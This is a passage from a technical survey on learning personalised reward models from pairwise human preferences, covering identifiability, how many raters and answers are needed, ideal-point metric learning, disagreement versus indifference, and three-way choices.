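The uniform gap assumption is much stronger than it looks. Suppose a user puts weight 1 − t on brevity and t on formality, and chooses between a brief response with features (1, 0) and a formal one with features (0, 1). The rewards are 1 − t and t, so requiring a gap of at least 0.2 rules out every user with t between 0.4 and 0.6. On another prompt, where the brief response has features (2, 0), the tie moves to t = 2/3. If the prompts vary enough, almost anyone who cares about both features will be nearly indifferent on some prompts.

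The gap also restricts the set of possible truths as a whole. Kang proves that two possible truths must recommend the same responses if their rewards differ everywhere by less than half the gap. If steps this small could lead from any possible truth to any other, all of them would recommend the same responses. For there to be anything to learn, the set must therefore consist of separate groups with no possible truths in between. The usual assumption that user vectors can lie anywhere within some bound does not meet this condition.

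Kang defends the gap as a way of ignoring quality differences too small to notice, and points out that human raters often disagree about close comparisons. A system can reasonably recommend either of two nearly equal responses. But treating such responses as identical doesn't produce a gap, because a chain of unnoticeable changes can lead from a good response to a bad one.

It seems better to drop the gap and count only mistakes larger than a chosen threshold ε > 0. The limit argument and the step from γ to exponentially rare mistakes both still work, so for any ε, the expected number of rounds in which the fitted model's average regret exceeds ε is finite. Total regret could still grow without limit through many small mistakes, but users might not mind those very much.

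### The simulation

Kang simulated 10 users with 10 latent features. Prompts and responses were vectors of length 5, and each feature was a weighted sum of products of their entries. Every user had 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses. By construction, the best response beat the second best by at least 1.00, and the median margin was 2.22. In each of 400,000 rounds, the system compared a response drawn from its own policy with one drawn uniformly at random.

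| η | Regret after 200,000 rounds | Regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Almost all the regret came early, as the upper bound predicts. But we can't tell from the curves whether regret is bounded or logarithmic. With a gap of about 1, the minimum increase under the lower bound would be less than 0.1 between rounds 200,000 and 400,000. Each row is also a single run, and all three runs used the same simulated users.

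The simulation doesn't test diversity either, because the user vectors had full rank and Kang did not run a low-diversity population for comparison. Sharing features also has no effect here, since a model with as many features as users is equivalent to fitting each user separately. An offline experiment with 10, 50 and 100 users is more informative, because 10 features do restrict the model for 50 and 100 users. Regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of comparisons for all three group sizes.

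### More raters or more answers from each

Developers need training data that covers the tastes new users might have. If 5% of people care about formality, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 20 raters includes none of them. With 100 raters, the chance is 0.6%. Collecting more answers from the same 20 raters doesn't reduce the 36% chance.

The error bound of Barreto and colleagues captures this trade-off. Suppose m randomly chosen raters give n answers each, and scale the loss on each answer to lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the data differs from the average loss over the whole population by at most

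(1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is the variance of the loss across one rater's answers, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance of average loss across raters, which is large when the model suits some raters much better than others. Extra answers per rater shrink only the V_within term. For a fixed total of mn answers, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different rater.

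To give a sense of scale, take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 answers:

| Raters | Answers each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited answers from each would lower the bound only to 0.042.

One answer per rater is too few for a shared-feature model, though, because the model also has to estimate each person's weights. To apply the bound to such a model, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the prediction, which requires a separate set of answers from every rater. If that set has 30 answers, a budget of 10,000 answers covers 322 raters and the bound is 0.038. Recruiting more people still helps, but much less than the first row of the table suggests.

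The bound also applies only to a model chosen before the data is seen. For a trained model, Barreto and colleagues add a term for the size of the model class. Their general estimate of this term grows with the product of the number of users, the number of prompts, and the square of the number of possible responses, so it is too large to be useful for language models. They give a tighter version for logistic regression on embeddings of bounded length.

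The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training prompts and pairs of responses, and a reward model built on Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model. The simulated preferences depended on 13 features, including response length, the share of adverbs and the amount of alliteration. Each simulated person liked each feature with probability p and disliked it otherwise, and always chose the response with the higher total score. The model had to learn its own features from these choices.

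Accuracy for 500 new people rose as the number of training raters went from 20 to 100, while error on the training raters themselves tended to increase. This fits the theory, but it doesn't test how to divide a fixed number of answers among raters, because Barreto and colleagues trained longer when there were more raters. Each rater supplied about the same number of answers, so 100 raters gave about five times as many as 20. The default setup, in which 60 raters supplied about 3,200 answers each, is also far from the case of one answer per rater.

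Better coverage of the 13 features may explain part of the gain. When p is 0.5, the eigenvalues of the average of w_u w_uᵀ over a very large population all equal 1. In a random sample of m raters, the smallest eigenvalue is roughly (1 − √(13/m))², which is 0.04 for 20 raters and 0.41 for 100. A sample of 20 therefore probably spans all 13 directions, but it barely covers the weakest one.

New people did not have to answer many questions. With 60 raters, p = 0.7 and 32 learned features, accuracy depended on the newcomer's number of answers as follows:

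| Answers from the new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A comparison with ordinary reward modelling shows why the features have to come from individual users' choices. Barreto and colleagues trained a model without telling it who made each choice, froze its 1,024 features, and fitted separate weights for each new person. With 10 answers per person, this did no better than using the same reward for everyone. Features that predict the average taste evidently captured little of how people differed, much as the model in the first example missed formality. (Fitting 1,024 weights to 10 answers would be hard even with good features, so this may not be the only reason.)

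The better predictions also led to better choices of response. Barreto and colleagues gave each model 30 answers from a new person, then had it pick from up to 40 candidate responses. The shared-feature model's pick had the higher true score for that person more often than the ordinary model's pick did, and this advantage grew with the number of candidates.

None of these populations lacked a feature entirely. The smallest eigenvalue of the population average of w_u w_uᵀ is 4p(1 − p), which is 0.84 for p = 0.7 and still 0.23 for p = 0.94, the most uniform population tested. Another test used different values of p for raters and new people. This mismatch reduced accuracy for both models, though much less for the shared-feature model. The raters still varied in every feature, so the test didn't cover the case where new people care about something that no rater does.

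The closest they came was an experiment in which existing reward models, trained on real people's preferences, served as users. They used eight such models on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, another preference dataset, and kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Each model in turn was the new user, with 50 answers for fitting its weights, and the others were the raters. Seven or nine raters can reveal at most that many directions of taste, so the held-out model's taste could easily have fallen outside their span. The shared-feature model still matched or beat the ordinary one in most cases. However, reward models average over many people and, as Barreto and colleagues note, tend to agree with one another, so their preferences are probably easier to predict than those of real individuals.

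## Which comparisons each user must answer

Even with a diverse population, we learn little about the shared features if each person answers too few questions or the wrong ones. The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, is closely related to the shared-feature model, and for it we can count exactly how many answers are enough.

### Ideal points and a shared distance

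In the ideal-point model, each item is a known list of d numbers, such as a text embedding, and each user has an ideal point in the same space. Given two items, a user prefers the one closer to their ideal point. All users measure distance with the same symmetric d × d matrix M, which the developers have to learn. If e_A is the embedding of item A and a_u is user u's ideal point, the squared distance between them is (e_A − a_u)ᵀM(e_A − a_u). The diagonal entries of M set how much each feature matters, and the off-diagonal entries let features interact. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* gives the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material depends on the price.

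Let q_u(A, B) be the squared distance to B minus the squared distance to A. It is positive when the user prefers A, and under Bradley–Terry it is the log-odds of choosing A. When we expand the squares, the term a_uᵀMa_u cancels, leaving

q_u(A, B) = e_BᵀMe_B − e_AᵀMe_A − 2a_uᵀM(e_B − e_A).

The last term multiplies two unknowns, M and a_u. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, get rid of the product by defining v_u = −2Ma_u:

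q_u(A, B) = e_BᵀMe_B − e_AᵀMe_A + v_u·(e_B − e_A).

This equation is linear in M and v_u, so if developers could observe q_u exactly, they would only have to solve a system of linear equations.

To get from v_u back to the ideal point, they would have to invert M. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* proves that, for a given M, the ideal point is identifiable if and only if M is positive definite, which means that a difference in any direction adds to the distance. If M ignores formality, for example, no comparison can reveal how formal a user's ideal response is. (It also has no effect on what the user prefers, so the paper measures errors in ideal points by the distance M defines.)

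The reward in this model is minus the squared distance, which equals −eᵀMe − v_u·e apart from an offset. This is a shared-feature model whose d + 1 features are eᵀMe, which every user weights by −1, and the d entries of e. The developers know every feature except eᵀMe. If M has rank r, we can write it as HᵀH, where H is an r × d matrix. Then r + 1 features are enough, namely the squared length of He and its r entries. The developers have to learn all of these, and they can learn H only up to a rotation or reflection, because these leave HᵀH unchanged.

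### Counting the unknowns

A symmetric matrix has D = d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and each v_u has d entries. With K users, there are D + dK unknowns. Each exact difference gives one equation, so the users must give at least D + dK answers in total. Each user must also give at least d answers, because only user u's answers depend on v_u.

Suppose that formality is the only feature, so M is a single positive number m. A user compares a response of formality 0 with one of formality 1, and the exact difference is −1. Many values of m fit this answer, each with its own ideal point, but they imply different answers to a second question:

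| m | Ideal formality | Formality 0 or 1? | Formality 0 or 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −1 | 6 |

The second answer determines both m and the user's ideal. Once m is known, one answer from each further user is enough, for a total of 1 + K answers.

The same division holds in higher dimensions. A user's first d answers, on suitable pairs, only tell us what v_u would be for each possible M. Every answer after that can supply one equation about M alone, and the users together need D of these. With 10 features and 50 users, the minimum is 555 answers, or about 11 each:

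| | One user alone | 50 users |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns in M | 55 | 55 |
| Unknowns in the user vectors v_u | 10 | 500 |
| Minimum number of exact answers | 65 | 555 |
| Answers per user | 65 | 11.1 |
| Minimum number of items | 66 | 66 |

The last row comes from a different argument. Adding a user's exact differences for A against B and B against C gives the difference for A against C. A set of n items therefore allows at most n − 1 independent comparisons. Canal and colleagues prove that the comparisons of all users, taken together, must include at least D + d independent ones. Otherwise we could change M and add the same vector to every v_u without changing any answer. The set must therefore contain at least D + d + 1 items, however many users there are.

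These numbers grow quickly with the dimension of the embeddings. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, each user would have to answer at least 4,096 questions, and the developers would need about 8.4 million items.

### Why the right number of answers may not be enough

Canal and colleagues give an example that meets all these conditions and still fails. It has two features, six items and three users, whom we can call X, Y and Z. There are 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 unknowns and nine answers:

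| User | Items compared |
|---|---|
| X | 3 and 5, 1 and 6, 1 and 4 |
| Y | 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 5 and 6 |
| Z | 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 6 |

Canal and colleagues drew the items at random and found numerically that the equations had no unique solution. This happens because Y and Z answer equivalent questions. Z compares items 2 and 6, but Y's answers about 2 and 5 and about 5 and 6 already cover that comparison. Two of each user's answers go towards v_u, which leaves one to give an equation about M. Y and Z give the same equation, so there are only two equations for M's three entries.

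Canal and colleagues' remedy is to divide each user's comparisons into d personal ones and at least one shared one, with D shared comparisons in total across users. They put the shared comparisons in a single order and, for each user, list that user's personal comparisons followed by everyone's shared ones. They call the design incremental if every comparison in every list includes at least one item that has not appeared earlier in that list. They prove that an incremental design determines M and every v_u with probability 1 when the items come from a continuous distribution.

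For 10 features and 50 users, the developers could arrange 66 items in a line. All the users can answer the same personal comparisons, which are the ten neighbouring pairs among the first 11 items. The other 55 neighbouring pairs determine M and have to be split among the users, with each pair going to one user, so 45 users get one extra pair and five get two. This uses exactly 555 answers.

Canal and colleagues also found a design that breaks the rule and still works, so the rule is stricter than necessary. They prove that random pairs are enough for a single user. With 10 features and 107 items, their formula implies that this user needs at most about 76 random pairs on average, compared with 65 chosen pairs. They conjecture that random pairs also work for several users.

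### When nobody answers more than d questions

Recruiting more users cannot make up for having too few answers from each one. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that if no user gives more than d exact answers, every positive definite M fits the data perfectly, even with infinitely many users. The result assumes that the items are in general position, as almost all finite sets of items are.

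The proof generalises the first answer in the formality table. For any alternative matrix M′, we need to find a vector v′_u for each user such that M′ gives the same answers as before. Each user adds d unknowns and at most d independent linear equations, so such a vector always exists.

The theorem relies on ideal points being arbitrary. In the proof, a user's alternative ideal point depends on which questions the user received. Developers can rule out such alternatives by assigning questions at random. Suppose a random half of a large population compares formality 0 with formality 1, and the other half compares 0 with 2. If the average ideal is ā, the average differences are m(1 − 2ā) and m(4 − 4ā). The second minus twice the first is 2m, so one exact answer per person determines m without determining anyone's ideal point. This calculation needs exact differences, because the average of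 many choice probabilities is not the logistic function of the average difference.

Wang and colleagues also get around their theorem by choosing items that are not in general position. Suppose there are two features, brevity and formality, so M has three separate entries.

- One user compares three responses that vary only in brevity. Two answers determine M's first diagonal entry, just as two answers determined m in the table.
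- A second user does the same with formality, which gives the other diagonal entry.
- A third user compares responses in which brevity and formality increase together. Two answers determine the sum of both diagonal entries and twice the off-diagonal one.

The three users' answers determine M completely, although no user answered more than d = 2 questions or revealed a full ideal point. The first user's answers show only the best level of brevity when formality stays fixed.

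If the items in a group lie in an r-dimensional subspace and are varied enough, r(r + 1)/2 users can determine distances within it by giving r + 1 answers each. Users answer as though their ideal points lay in the subspace, even when those points lie outside it. Developers can then find M by solving linear equations that combine the results from several subspaces. If the subspaces are lines, each gives one number, so 10 features require at least 55 lines. With one user per line and two answers per user, that comes to 110 exact answers.

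To use this with text, developers could rewrite the same response at several levels of formality, but the embeddings would probably not fall exactly on a line. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, recovery worked well when items were close to their lines and could fail when items were farther from them.

### What changes when answers are noisy choices

Real users pick A or B and do not report exact differences. Under Bradley–Terry, unlimited repeats of each question would still reveal q_u, so all the conditions above would apply unchanged. (Choices without errors would leave the scale of M open, but this would not affect the ideal points or the rankings.)

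With a limited number of noisy choices, 555 answers are no longer enough to recover M exactly. Canal and colleagues bound the squared error in M plus the average squared error in the user vectors, for random pairs and users. If the entries of M and v_u are of ordinary size, the bound is proportional to

√((d² + dK)/n),

where n is the total number of answers. For 10 features and 50 users, it takes 60,000 answers, or 1,200 per user, to bring this square root down to 0.1. The bound also contains a constant that depends on how widely the items are spread, and Canal and colleagues leave open how it changes with d. On the other hand, the bound may be pessimistic about the rate. When a model is correct and has a fixed number of unknowns, the squared error of a maximum-likelihood fit usually falls in proportion to 1/n, which is much faster than 1/√n.

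Adding users helps, but if each user gives N_p answers, the square root approaches √(d/N_p) and never goes below it. This is partly because other users' answers can't determine a user's ideal point, but a standard fit can also get M wrong.

Suppose every user makes one choice between formality 0 and 1 and one between formality 1 and 2. The log-odds of choosing the less formal response are higher by 2m in the second pair, whatever the user's ideal point. If developers fit m and all the ideal points by maximum likelihood, with no limits on the ideal points, their estimate of m approaches twice the true value as the number of users grows. This happens because the fit has one free ideal point for every two choices and adjusts the ideal points to match noise in those choices.

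The choices do determine m, however, so the problem is one of estimation rather than identifiability. Among users who chose the less formal response exactly once, the ratio of the number who did so in the second pair to the number who did so in the first approaches e^(2m) as the number of users grows. This holds regardless of how the ideal points are distributed, so half the logarithm of the ratio approaches m.

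Wang and colleagues include a separate term for this kind of bias in their error bound and suggest reducing it with more answers per user or a statistical correction. Noisy choices also required much more data in their simulations. With 10 features, they used 80 lines, 60 users per line and four choices per user, for a total of 19,200 choices, compared with the minimum of 110 exact answers. The error fell as they added lines, and recovery began to be useful above 55 lines.

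Canal and colleagues also tested whether people share a distance, using a dataset in which 48 people compared every pair of 37 colours. Each colour had three features: lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, a shared M predicted held-out choices slightly better than a separate M for each person. With more pairs, separate matrices did better. This suggests that people's distances differ somewhat, and that sharing one helps mainly when data are scarce. Separate matrices are also unusually easy to learn here, because with only three features one person needs just nine exact answers.

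### Giving each user fewer free numbers

The impossibility theorem depends on each user having d free numbers. In the distance-based version of PAL, each user has only J − 1 free weights, because a user's ideal point is a weighted average of J prototype points. Chen and colleagues point out that, when PAL's feature map is linear, this is the model of Canal and colleagues with prototypes added. With 10 features, 50 users and three prototypes, there are at most 55 unknowns for the shared metric, 30 for the prototypes and 100 for the users' weights. The total is 185, or fewer than four per user.

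Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss on new pairs, for K known users, exceeds the best achievable loss by at most the order of

√((d² + Jd + JK)/(K N_p)),

leaving out logarithms. With enough users this is about √(J/N_p), compared with √(d/N_p) without prototypes. But "enough" can be a very large number. With 4,096-number embeddings and eight prototypes, JK does not overtake d² until there are about two million users.

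For new users, the bound is of order √((d² + dJ²)/K) + √(J/N_p). For fixed d and J, the first term depends only on K, the number of training users, so collecting more answers from each of them does not reduce it. With the same embeddings, this term stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until there are at least 17 million training users.

Both results concern predictions, so they don't guarantee that PAL finds the right M or the right prototypes. They also assume a linear map and items drawn at random from a sphere, whereas PAL's experiments on language and images use small neural networks. In practice PAL may need far fewer users than these bounds suggest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of prototypes cannot represent a new user whose ideal point lies outside the prototypes' convex hull. More data from existing users would not remove this limitation.

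We can count answers in the same way for the shared-feature model with a linear map V. Each user has k free weights, and V has k(d − k) free parameters once we allow for the change of basis. Each user's first k answers are needed to fit that user's weights, so only later answers can constrain V. If no user gives more than k exact answers, almost any V fits, for the same reason that any M fitted before.

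With d = 4,096 and k = 8, V has 32,704 free numbers. With 1,000 users, each would have to give about 33 answers on top of the first eight, or 41 in total. With 100,000 users, nine answers each would match the number of unknowns. These are minimums for exact log-odds, and a poor choice of pairs could still leave V undetermined. Canal and colleagues get a similar result for the ideal-point model when M has rank r. Users must make on the order of dr + Kr choices in total, which is about r per user when there are many users.

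### When users have to judge the same pairs

None of these counts requires two users to judge the same pair. The embeddings connect different pairs because the same M or V applies to all of them. If the developers instead give each pair its own free vector of feature differences, only users who judge both pairs connect one to the other.

In the running example, users 1 and 2 had log-odds of 0.5 and −1.5 on a third pair, so user 3's had to be −1. Now suppose that only user 1 judges that pair. We learn that the difference in brevity is 0.5 but learn nothing about the difference in formality, so user 3's log-odds could be anything. With k features, we generally need k users to judge a pair before we can work out its feature differences, even if we already know all the user vectors.

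Learning the user vectors takes still more overlap. If no pair has more than k raters, almost any set of user vectors fits the exact log-odds, because we can solve for each pair's k feature differences separately. This is the result of Wang and colleagues with users and pairs swapped. A table with N users and P pairs has k(N + P − k) unknowns after allowing for the change of basis, so the average pair needs at least k + k(N − k)/P raters. With eight features, 1,000 users and 10,000 pairs, that is about 8.8 raters per pair.

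Some real datasets have a little overlap. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* uses, has 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per instance. In a free table, four raters per pair could support at most three features, and even that assumes exact log-odds. If each response has its own vector, users can also overlap by judging the same response in different pairs, as Y and Z did, but not if each user sees newly generated responses.

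A feature map over text can take the place of overlap. Features can play the same role in ranking problems with a single set of preferences. If nobody compares items across two groups, an ordinary ranking model cannot place the groups on a common scale. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) notes that a linear utility model can remain identifiable in this case because the same parameters apply to every item.

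LoRe has this kind of structure. Eldagla and colleagues describe it as applying one shared matrix to frozen text embeddings, so answers about different pairs all provide information about that matrix. In principle, users don't need to compare any of the same pairs if they answer enough questions and the pairs are varied enough.

The replacement works only if the map is restricted. A neural network flexible enough to assign any features to any pair is equivalent to a free table. If each pair had only one rater, it could fit the data perfectly with a single feature, by giving every user a weight of 1 and setting each pair's feature difference to match its rater's answer. We would learn nothing from that fit about how users differ.

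This helps explain why Shenfeld and colleagues call learning without overlap "ill-posed". PReF's feature map is a neural network, and the singular value decomposition it starts from also needs overlap. Suppose we code the answers as +1 and −1 and fill the blanks with zeros. If each pair has only one rater, no two users' rows have non-zero entries in the same column, so the rows are orthogonal. The strongest patterns in the decomposition are then just the users who answered the most questions.

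Shenfeld and colleagues are therefore right about free tables and about PReF's starting point, but their statement is too strong for a linear map over fixed embeddings. They report that PReF could not use PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences, in its original form because the way it was collected prevented overlap, so they added synthetic labels.

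## What binary and anonymous answers hide about differences between users

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two responses once, and 500 choose A. Perhaps everyone finds the choice hard and might choose differently tomorrow. Perhaps half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Or perhaps nobody has a preference, and people click at random because the interface requires an answer. The data look the same in all three cases, but developers would want to average out indecision in the first, personalise responses in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

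The counts of answers per user depend on developers knowing which answers came from the same person. Here, answers are anonymous if nothing links one person's answers to each other. Anonymous answers can at best reveal how tastes are distributed across the population, and often can't reveal even that if each answer is only "A" or "B".

### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate the three explanations without assuming Bradley–Terry or any features. When user u sees a pair, the user may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, each with some probability. Let m_u be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and let a_u be the probability of having no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population's view of the pair:

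- mean preference, μ, is the average of m_u;
- persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m_u across users;
- non-binary mass, α, is the average of a_u.

If people with no preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose, the share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous binary answers therefore determine μ, but they restrict τ and α only through two limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both limits follow from |m_u| ≤ 1 − a_u, which holds because a person can lean towards A or B only on occasions when they have a preference. Averaging over users gives the limit on α. Since m_u lies between −1 and 1, m_u² is at most |m_u|. The average of m_u², which equals τ + μ², is therefore at most 1 − α.

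Every combination within these limits occurs in some population. If all users are alike, τ is zero. If each user always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference, τ is as large as it can be. Mixing two such populations gives any value in between. For example, all of these populations produce a 70–30 split, so μ = 0.4:

| Population | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 70% | 0 | 0 |
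| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.6 |

Only a unanimous result rules out all the alternatives. More anonymous answers don't help, because they only measure the 70% more precisely.

### Repeat questions and an option to abstain

Developers can learn τ, the variance across people of their average answer m_u, by asking each person the same question twice and coding a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If a person's two answers are independent draws from the same probabilities, the expected product of those answers is m_u². Averaging the products over people gives τ + μ², where μ is the mean of m_u. Subtracting μ² leaves τ, which is the covariance between the two answers.

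We can also get τ by comparing how often people disagree with each other and with themselves. Two people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person asked the same question twice gives different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, so τ is twice the difference. With a 70–30 split, two people disagree 42% of the time. If people contradict themselves 30% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24, as in the last row of the table.

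But that doesn't show that 60% of people have no preference, because repeats carry no information about α beyond the two limits. To learn α, developers can let people abstain and count how many do. Abstentions in turn carry no information about τ beyond the limits, so separating all three explanations of a 50–50 split takes both remedies:

| Explanation of a 50–50 split | Same answer when asked twice | Share who abstain |
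|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indecisive | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

The repeat method depends on people answering afresh each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, an indecisive population looks the same as two opposed camps. Abstentions can also be misread, since some people may abstain to avoid reading two long responses.

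A single "can't choose" button also mixes different reasons for abstaining. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for ties and for responses people can't compare would reveal how common each is. Repeating a question with the abstain option would show whether the same people keep abstaining. A single button may still be worth having, because in the simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), letting people report indecision made learning much faster, even when their reports didn't distinguish indifference from a conflict between priorities.

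None of this shows why people disagree. A large τ could mean that people have different values or that they consistently understand the instructions differently.

### How many answers this takes

Saravanan and colleagues turn the three quantities into a rule for each pair. If α is above a threshold, ask for more information. Otherwise, personalise if τ is above a threshold, and treat the disagreement as noise if it isn't. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true τ or α and its threshold. For Q pairs, the rule makes the right decision on all of them with probability at least 1 − δ if each pair has

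- 128 ln(6Q/δ)/Γ² anonymous answers,
- 32 ln(6Q/δ)/Γ² pairs of repeated answers, and
- 2 ln(6Q/δ)/Γ² answers with the option to abstain.

In the simulation, Q was 360, both thresholds were 0.15, and Γ was 0.13. For 95% confidence, the formulas require about 81,000 anonymous answers, 20,000 repeats and 1,300 answers with the abstain option for every pair. The simulation used 512 anonymous answers, at most 64 repeats and at most 64 answers with the abstain option.

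The 360 pairs fell into three equal groups, one for each correct decision, with the same values of μ in each group. Using anonymous answers alone was therefore no better than guessing, which is right a third of the time. The rule based on repeats never led to a request for more information, and the rule based on abstentions never led to personalisation, so each could be right for at most two-thirds of the pairs. Only the combined rule could get every pair right, and Saravanan and colleagues report that it did so reliably. That seems a little generous, because with 64 repeats the standard error of τ is about 0.12, nearly as large as Γ. The rule would therefore wrongly lead to personalisation for about one in seven of the pairs where disagreement was mostly noise.

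The experiments all used data generated from the constructions in the proofs, so they confirm the algebra but don't test whether people answer repeated questions independently or abstain only when they have no preference.

In language-model data, each prompt usually produces new responses, so even 64 repeats of one pair would be a lot. But developers who only want the average τ over many pairs need just three answers per pair, two from one person and one from another. They can calculate it by subtracting the average product of different people's answers from the average product of the same person's two answers.

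### If the coin isn't fair

Saravanan and colleagues assume that users with no preference choose by flipping a fair coin, because this is the most favorable case for binary answers to be informative. Real users may instead have habits, such as clicking whichever response comes first. If users with no preference choose A with probability λ, the average answer is μ + (2λ − 1)α instead of μ, so even the mean preference is uncertain.

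Suppose 60% of people choose A. If developers don't know λ, then μ could be anything from −0.4 to 0.6. At the lower end, 40% of people prefer B and the other 60% have no preference but click A out of habit, so A would win a majority even though nobody prefers it.

Randomising the order of the responses would deal with a habit of clicking the first one, but not a habit of clicking the longer one. Repeating the comparisons doesn't solve this either, because a stable habit looks the same as a stable preference.

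### Opposed users cancel out

Stronger assumptions about preferences might help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the developers already know the features, so only the distribution of user vectors is unknown. In this setting, infinitely many users each answer one binary question.

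Even this is not enough. If half the users have the vector w and half have −w, the share choosing A in a pair with feature difference δ is

½σ(w·δ) + ½σ(−w·δ) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair splits 50–50, whatever w is. The developers can't tell whether people are divided over brevity, divided over formality or simply indifferent.

The same cancellation occurs when the population leans one way. If 60% of users have the vector w and 40% have −w, the share choosing A is 0.4 + 0.2σ(w·δ). The share is the same if 20% of users have the vector w and the other 80% choose at random. But in the first population, 40% of users want the opposite of what the majority wants, while in the second, nobody objects to giving the 20% what they want.

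In general, single binary answers depend only on the difference between the densities of users at w and at −w. If tastes vary smoothly, as in a Gaussian population, many users will have near-opposites, and the answers don't determine how many opposed users there are. If there are finitely many types of user, none indifferent and no two exactly opposed, nothing cancels and single binary answers do determine the population. But this result depends on the exact shape of the logistic function, so I don't expect it to be much use with real data.

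### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram and colleagues show that the problem goes away if each user picks a favourite from three responses instead of two. They use the standard extension of Bradley–Terry, in which a user chooses each response with probability proportional to e raised to its reward.

Suppose two responses have reward 0 for everyone, and a third has reward 1 for half the users and −1 for the other half. Users who like the third response choose it 57.6% of the time, and users who dislike it choose it 15.5% of the time, for an average of 36.6%. This is above the 33.3% expected if everyone were indifferent, because the first group raises the share more than the second lowers it. In a two-way choice, the gain and loss are equal, so the average stays at 50%.

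Now take three equally formal responses with brevity 0, 1 and 2, and three populations that each consist of two equal, opposed camps:

| Users' weights (brevity, formality) | Any pair | Brevity 0 | Brevity 1 | Brevity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 50% each | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 50% each | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| (0, 2) and (0, −2) | 50% each | 33% | 33% | 33% |

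Two-way comparisons cannot distinguish these populations, but the three-way choices show which feature people disagree about and how strongly they feel about it. When people disagree about brevity, they rarely choose the middle response, because it is nobody's favourite.

The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. It says that three-way choices determine the whole distribution of user vectors under these conditions:

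- The features of the three responses vary over an open region that includes zero, so developers can observe small differences in every direction.
- Which responses a user sees does not depend on the user's tastes.
- The moments of the distribution (its mean, variances and so on) are finite and don't grow too fast. Gaussian distributions satisfy this.

The theorem assumes the features are known. If developers also have to learn them, they can still change the basis without changing the predicted choices, because three-way choices, like binary ones, depend only on rewards. The theorem also doesn't identify any individual's vector. Developers might learn that 30% of users dislike formality without learning which users those are.

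Chidambaram and colleagues tested the difference by simulating three personalities described by five traits. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of users. Each user chose once between short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". An algorithm then tried to sort the users into types and train a language model for each type. The table shows how accurately the best of these models predicted each personality's choices.

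| Training | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Sorted using three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Sorted using binary choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but it remained far below the models' accuracy with known personalities. Better identifiability may not explain the whole gain, because one choice from three also carries more information than one choice from two.

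### Correlated rewards

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a matching conclusion with a different model, the correlated probit. It gives each of n responses its own random reward instead of using features. The n rewards follow a joint Gaussian distribution with unknown means and an unknown covariance matrix Σ, and a person picks the response with the highest reward. The correlations matter for personalisation because they show what liking one response implies about liking another.

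The probability that response i beats response j depends only on the difference between their mean rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariances are. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with three or more responses, infinitely many other combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities as any given one.

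With three or more responses, there are too few pairwise probabilities to determine the means and Σ. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes no choices. After accounting for this, three responses leave four unknowns, two in the means and two in Σ, but give only three pairwise probabilities. With n responses, there are n − 2 more unknowns than pairs.

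Asking people to pick the best of three supplies the missing equations. Together with the pairwise results, it gives the probability of every ranking:

P(i beats j, and j beats k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the best of the three).

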